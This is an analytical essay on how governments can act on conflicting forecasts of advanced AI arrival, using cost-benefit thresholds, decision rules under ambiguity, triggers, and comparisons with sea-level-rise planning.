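Individual forecasters can change their dates faster than a legislature can pass a law. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's November forecast was also a surprise, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied.

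### When the inconsistency changes a decision

Suppose a measure costs C and prevents a loss of B if advanced AI arrives within 20 years. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs B if AI arrives in that time, or pB on average, where p is the probability that it does. The measure is therefore worth its cost when

p > C / B.

Adamczewski's tables of the 2023 ESPAI answers give three possible values for p. The median for HLMI is 50% in one format and 30% in the other, and the fixed-years median for FAOL is 2%.

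| Loss prevented | Probability needed | Using 50% | Using 30% | Using 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the cost | 1% | Act | Act | Act |
| 10 times the cost | 10% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| 3 times the cost | 33% | Act | Don't act | Don't act |

All three figures justify the measure if the loss is more than 50 times the cost, and none does if the loss is less than twice the cost. Between those limits, the gap between tasks and occupations affects far more decisions than the gap between formats, which changes the choice only if the loss is between 2 and 3.3 times the cost. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% both justify a measure if the loss is more than five times its cost. According to Patel, the two agreed that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

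Choosing the wrong format may not cost much, even when the formats disagree. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of B = 3C if the forecast event happened. A government that acts when the true probability is 30% wastes 0.1C on average, because the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.9C. If the true probability is 50% and it doesn't act, it loses 0.5C on average. If it thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, it should act, at a cost of C, because their average of 40% is above the break-even probability of one third. Finding out which figure was right would reduce its average cost to 0.95C, so for a $1 billion measure, settling the dispute would be worth at most $50 million.

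Confusing tasks with occupations can lead to larger losses. At B = 10C, acting when the true probability is 2% wastes 0.8C, and failing to act when it is 50% loses 4C. But before treating 2% and 50% as rival estimates of one probability, a government should ask which milestone would cause the loss it wants to prevent. If the worry is that nobody will be able to earn a wage, FAOL is probably the closer match. If the worry is a cyberattack, neither milestone is very close, because software can break into a power grid long before a machine can replace a surgeon. Since machines that can do every task can also carry out a cyberattack, the HLMI figure is a minimum for the probability that machines can do so, and the measure may be justified even if that figure is below C/B.

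The 2% also depends on using the median FAOL answer. The mean was 12.3%, because a minority gave much higher probabilities. A government that thought each respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean, and at B = 10C it would act on the occupations question as well.

### Rules for acting on a range

A government that can't decide between these figures might accept the whole range from 2% to 50%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for acting on such a range, and they disagree about the example:

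| Rule | B = 100C | B = 10C | B = 3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, all three figures averaged | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Best worst case | Act | Act | Act |
| Least regret | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Any option that some probability supports | Act | Either | Either |
| Hill's rule, low stakes (30% to 50%) | Act | Act | No verdict |
| Hill's rule, high stakes (2% to 50%) | Act | No verdict | No verdict |

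An expected-value calculation needs a single probability, and the average of 50%, 30% and 2% is about 27%. This is below the 33% needed at B = 3C, so the government would not act. If it left out FAOL, the average would be 40% and it would act. The decision therefore depends on weights that nobody has a good way to choose, and the pooled figure doesn't show this.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by its expected result under the least favorable probability in the range. For doing nothing, that is the highest probability, 50%, which gives an expected loss of half of B. A government following this rule therefore acts whenever B is more than 2C and ignores every lower probability. If one more survey raised the top of the range to 90%, the government would start paying for measures that prevent losses of only 1.2 times their cost,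 even if everyone else's answers had fallen.

To minimize regret, the government compares each option with the best choice it could have made at each probability. At B = 3C, the maximum regret is 0.94C for acting (if the probability is 2%) and 0.5C for doing nothing (if it is 50%), so the government does nothing. In this example, the rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, 26%.

The main objection is that an option the government rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a larger program that would leave the country 2C worse off if AI doesn't arrive in time and C better off if it does. At 50%, this program leaves the country only 0.5C worse off on average, so the maximum regret for doing nothing rises to 1.0C. The maximum regret is still 0.94C for the original measure and is 1.88C for the new program. The government now takes the original measure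 because the larger program was proposed, even though it rejects that program.

A more permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range. At B = 10C and B = 3C, officials may either act or do nothing, so they can pick whichever they already preferred. They can also waste money by applying the rule to one measure at a time. Suppose two measures cost $1 billion each. One is worth $2.2 billion if AI arrives within 20 years, and the other is worth $1.2 billion if it doesn't. The rule allows both, because the first is worth its cost at a probability of 50% and the second is at 2%. Together they cost $2 billion, but the pair is worth at most $1.7 billion on average at any probability in the range.

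Brian Hill, an economist and philosopher, would require more confidence when more is at stake. The government might be fairly confident in a range of 30% to 50% for HLMI, but very confident only in the wider range of 2% to 50%, which allows for the answers about occupations. It could use the narrow range for a $1 million measure and the wide range for a $10 billion one. If it acts only when every probability in the range supports acting, then at B = 10C it would approve the small measure but reach no verdict on the large one.

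This matches how many people behave, since they will try a restaurant on a hunch but not buy a house on one. Governments, however, face high stakes whether or not they act. A more serious danger calls for a wider range of probabilities, which makes it harder for prevention to be the better choice under every probability in the range. If Hill's approach is used with the worst-case rule instead, a wider range makes action more likely. Raising the stakes can therefore make a government more or less likely to act, depending on which rule it combines with Hill's approach.

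At B = 100C, all of these rules recommend acting. A government may therefore do better by looking for measures with a high ratio of benefit to cost than by choosing among the rules.

### Looking for plans that rarely fail

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out robust decision making in a 2003 book for RAND, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions, without first estimating how likely each combination is. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, revise it and run it again. Decision-makers then choose among plans knowing the weaknesses of each.

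For the AI measure, the assumptions would include the arrival date, the size of the loss and the time the measure takes to set up. If setup takes five years, the measure fails in every future where AI arrives before 2032, including the one Lifland and colleagues expect. The analysts might then add a measure that takes six months, such as emergency powers to inspect AI laboratories. People can agree that the original plan fails if AI arrives before 2032 without agreeing on how likely that is.

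The robust approach usually still needs probabilities at the end. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme floods at their next upgrade. They first identified the conditions in which this would pass a cost-benefit test, then asked whether those conditions were likely enough to justify the expense. A fully probabilistic analysis led to similar recommendations. With the robust approach, however, planners need only judge whether a few dangerous conditions are more or less likely than a threshold. The C/B comparison is a simple version of this test.

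### What sea-level planners do

Sea-level planners also have to use expert judgements that disagree. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that very high emissions would probably raise the sea by 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100. That range excluded the most contested possibilities for rapid ice loss, including the results of the 2019 expert elicitation. The IPCC said separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters. If it had averaged everything into one range, coastal planners would have had a figure that was possibly too low for designing a nuclear power station, though higher than they needed for a footpath.

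England's Environment Agency deals with the same uncertainty by planning in stages, an approach called adaptive pathways. Planners work out how much sea-level rise each defence can withstand and what should replace it after that. To find the latest moment to decide, they count back from that point by the time it takes to build the replacement. The agency's 2012 plan for the Thames estuary assumed a rise of 90 centimeters by 2100 but included options for up to 2.7 meters. The agency monitors the sea and other indicators and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising some of London's river defences from 2065 to 2050.

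This works well for the Thames because the sea rises a few millimeters a year and anyone can read a tide gauge. AI has no equivalent gauge, and a government that waits for a signal may have months to respond instead of decades.

### RAND's advice for AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend a mixture of these methods in their 2026 review for RAND. They would use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to find a best-guess date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and they could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Scenarios deserve attention if they are plausible, have serious consequences and would be hard to handle.

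Policies differ in how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it comes early, while a wait-and-see approach to helping workers makes sense only if it comes late.

They also distinguish between when an AI system first has an ability, when people use it widely, and when it changes society. Security policy should respond to the ability itself, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone can buy it. Employment policy can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, but governments would have to start preparing earlier, because legislating for better unemployment insurance and building up retraining programs takes years. In exercises in 2024,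 participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

People often argue for assuming an early date because preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little. Sarma and colleagues accept this argument for work such as testing AI systems, which is useful anyway. But they warn that regulation can favor large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. In the C/B comparison, these are reasons to think that C is larger than the budget shows, but they don't make an early arrival less likely.

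Their other main tool is a trigger, an observable event that prompts a government to reconsider its assumptions. They suggest two triggers, AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Elsewhere in the review, they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after either. The two positions are compatible if a trigger starts a reassessment instead of an action. But officials can finish a reassessment without acting, and people who disagreed about the forecast will probably disagree about the reassessment too.

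### Whether triggers avoid probabilities

Choosing which scenarios to plan for involves some judgement about how likely they are. HLMI arriving next week would have serious consequences and be very hard to handle, but no one plans for it because it isn't plausible. Planners who leave out a scenario have judged it too unlikely to matter, even if they never state a probability.

Triggers rely on probabilities too, as an extension of the earlier example shows. Suppose the government can wait for a trigger and take the measure only if it goes off. If AI is going to arrive within 20 years, there is an 80% chance that the trigger gives enough warning, and otherwise the government suffers the full loss. If AI isn't going to arrive, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. With B = 10C, the average cost of waiting is

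0.8pC + 0.2p(10C) + 0.1(1 − p)C = (0.1 + 2.7p)C.

Acting now costs C, so waiting is cheaper if p is below one third.

| Probability of AI within 20 years | Never act | Act now | Wait for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20C | 1.00C | 0.15C |
| 30% | 3.00C | 1.00C | 0.91C |
| 50% | 5.00C | 1.00C | 1.45C |

Without the trigger, acting was better under both HLMI figures at B = 10C. With it, a government that uses 30% should wait and one that uses 50% should act now, so the question format now affects the decision. The trigger also reduces the loss from a wrong choice, though the government still needs a forecast. Waiting is best at 2% and 30%, and at 50% it is only 0.45C worse than acting now. Acting now is 0.85C worse than waiting if the probability is 2%.

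The government also has to estimate how reliable the trigger is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the chance of enough warning fell from 80% to 60%, waiting would be better only when p was below 20%, so acting now would again be the better choice under both HLMI figures. Difficulty in measuring AI is therefore a reason to act earlier, even for a government whose forecast hasn't changed.

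### Different dates in different departments

Two government departments can sensibly plan for different dates while using the same forecast. ESPAI's combined forecast puts the probability of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If a department's measure would prevent a loss ten times its cost, a 10% probability is enough to justify it, so the department should be ready by 2027. If another department's measure would prevent a loss only twice its cost, the threshold is 50%, and that department could plan for 2047.

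California has used this approach for sea-level rise. Its 2018 guidance gave planners in San Francisco several figures for 2100 under high emissions. They could use 3.4 feet for projects such as an unpaved coastal trail and 6.9 feet, which the guidance put at a 1-in-200 chance, for homes. For critical infrastructure such as a sewage works, they were to consider 10.2 feet, a figure based on extreme ice loss in Antarctica that had no probability attached. The state dropped the 10.2-foot figure in 2024, so planners who had relied on it had prepared for a scenario that the state's advisers no longer supported.

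A government can lose money when its departments use different probabilities for the same event. Suppose a labor ministry believes the 50% figure for HLMI and pays $450 million for insurance that will pay $1 billion if HLMI arrives within 20 years. The finance ministry believes the 30% figure and sells an insurer the same protection for $350 million. If HLMI arrives in that time, the two $1 billion payments cancel out, so the government loses $100 million whether or not it arrives, just as Ruth lost money to the bookmaker.

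Government departments can undermine each other by acting on contradictory forecasts. An industry ministry might cite the forecasts for 2027 to get money for faster AI development, while a regulator cites the later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) to postpone safety rules. The country would then get faster AI development with fewer safeguards. Neither forecast supports that combination, because someone who believed the early date would want the safeguards now, and someone who believed the late date would see less reason to hurry development. A government could avoid this by giving every department the same probabilities for each milestone and letting them differ only in the costs and losses they compare.

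Policy can also change when advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that became a target for the whole industry, partly because companies feared falling behind it. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may similarly attract money and talent that bring it closer, or persuade governments to slow it down. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That figure assumes that nobody slows development. If it frightened governments into slowing development and no superintelligence appeared, the forecast would look wrong even if it had correctly described what would happen without a slowdown.

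For a measure that changes the date, a single forecast is not enough. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the probability of a disastrous arrival within 20 years from p₀ to p₁. It is worth its cost if

(p₀ − p₁)B > C.

If B = 10C, the policy has to lower the probability by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. A government can't tell from a forecast of 30% or 50% whether the policy would do that. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the date would change under different policies, which the ESPAI timing questions don't cover. Adding such questions is the most useful change to a survey for policymakers.

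### What a forecast should disclose

Even specialists can misstate what a survey asked. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. They also describe the ESPAI result using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers most professions, although ESPAI asked about every task. Both errors make the 69-year gap look easier to explain than it is. A policymaker who reads only the summary can't catch them, so a forecast should come with the exact question.

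A policy document that cites a forecast should state the month in which the forecasters answered and the conditions they had to assume, such as no disruption to science or no deliberate slowdown. It should report the results for each question wording separately before combining them, along with the range of individual answers and the method of combining. If the forecast is conditional on the event happening at all, the document should give the probability that it happens in the same sentence as the date.

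Policymakers should also know who made the forecast and how accurate that group has been before. Todd's comparison of superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders covers only 18 months and mostly concerns nearer events than HLMI, but even a short record is more informative than a job title. Policymakers should consider financial interests too, since forecasters such as Hassabis and Legg know a great deal about AI but work for a company that sells it.

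Most of this fits in a paragraph. For the 2023 ESPAI, it could read:

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do human work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them for it. One group estimated how long it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and the median answer was 20 years. A second group gave the probability that machines could do every task within 20 years, and the median was 30%. Both groups assumed that science would continue without major disruption. A third group, without that assumption, gave the probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 years, and the median was 2%. The middle 70% of the probabilities ran from 4% to 75% for tasks and from 0% to 30% for occupations. No one answered more than one version, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers for tasks and occupations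 differ so much.

An official who presents these figures to a minister should add one line stating the lowest probability that would justify the measure being considered and which of the figures are above it.
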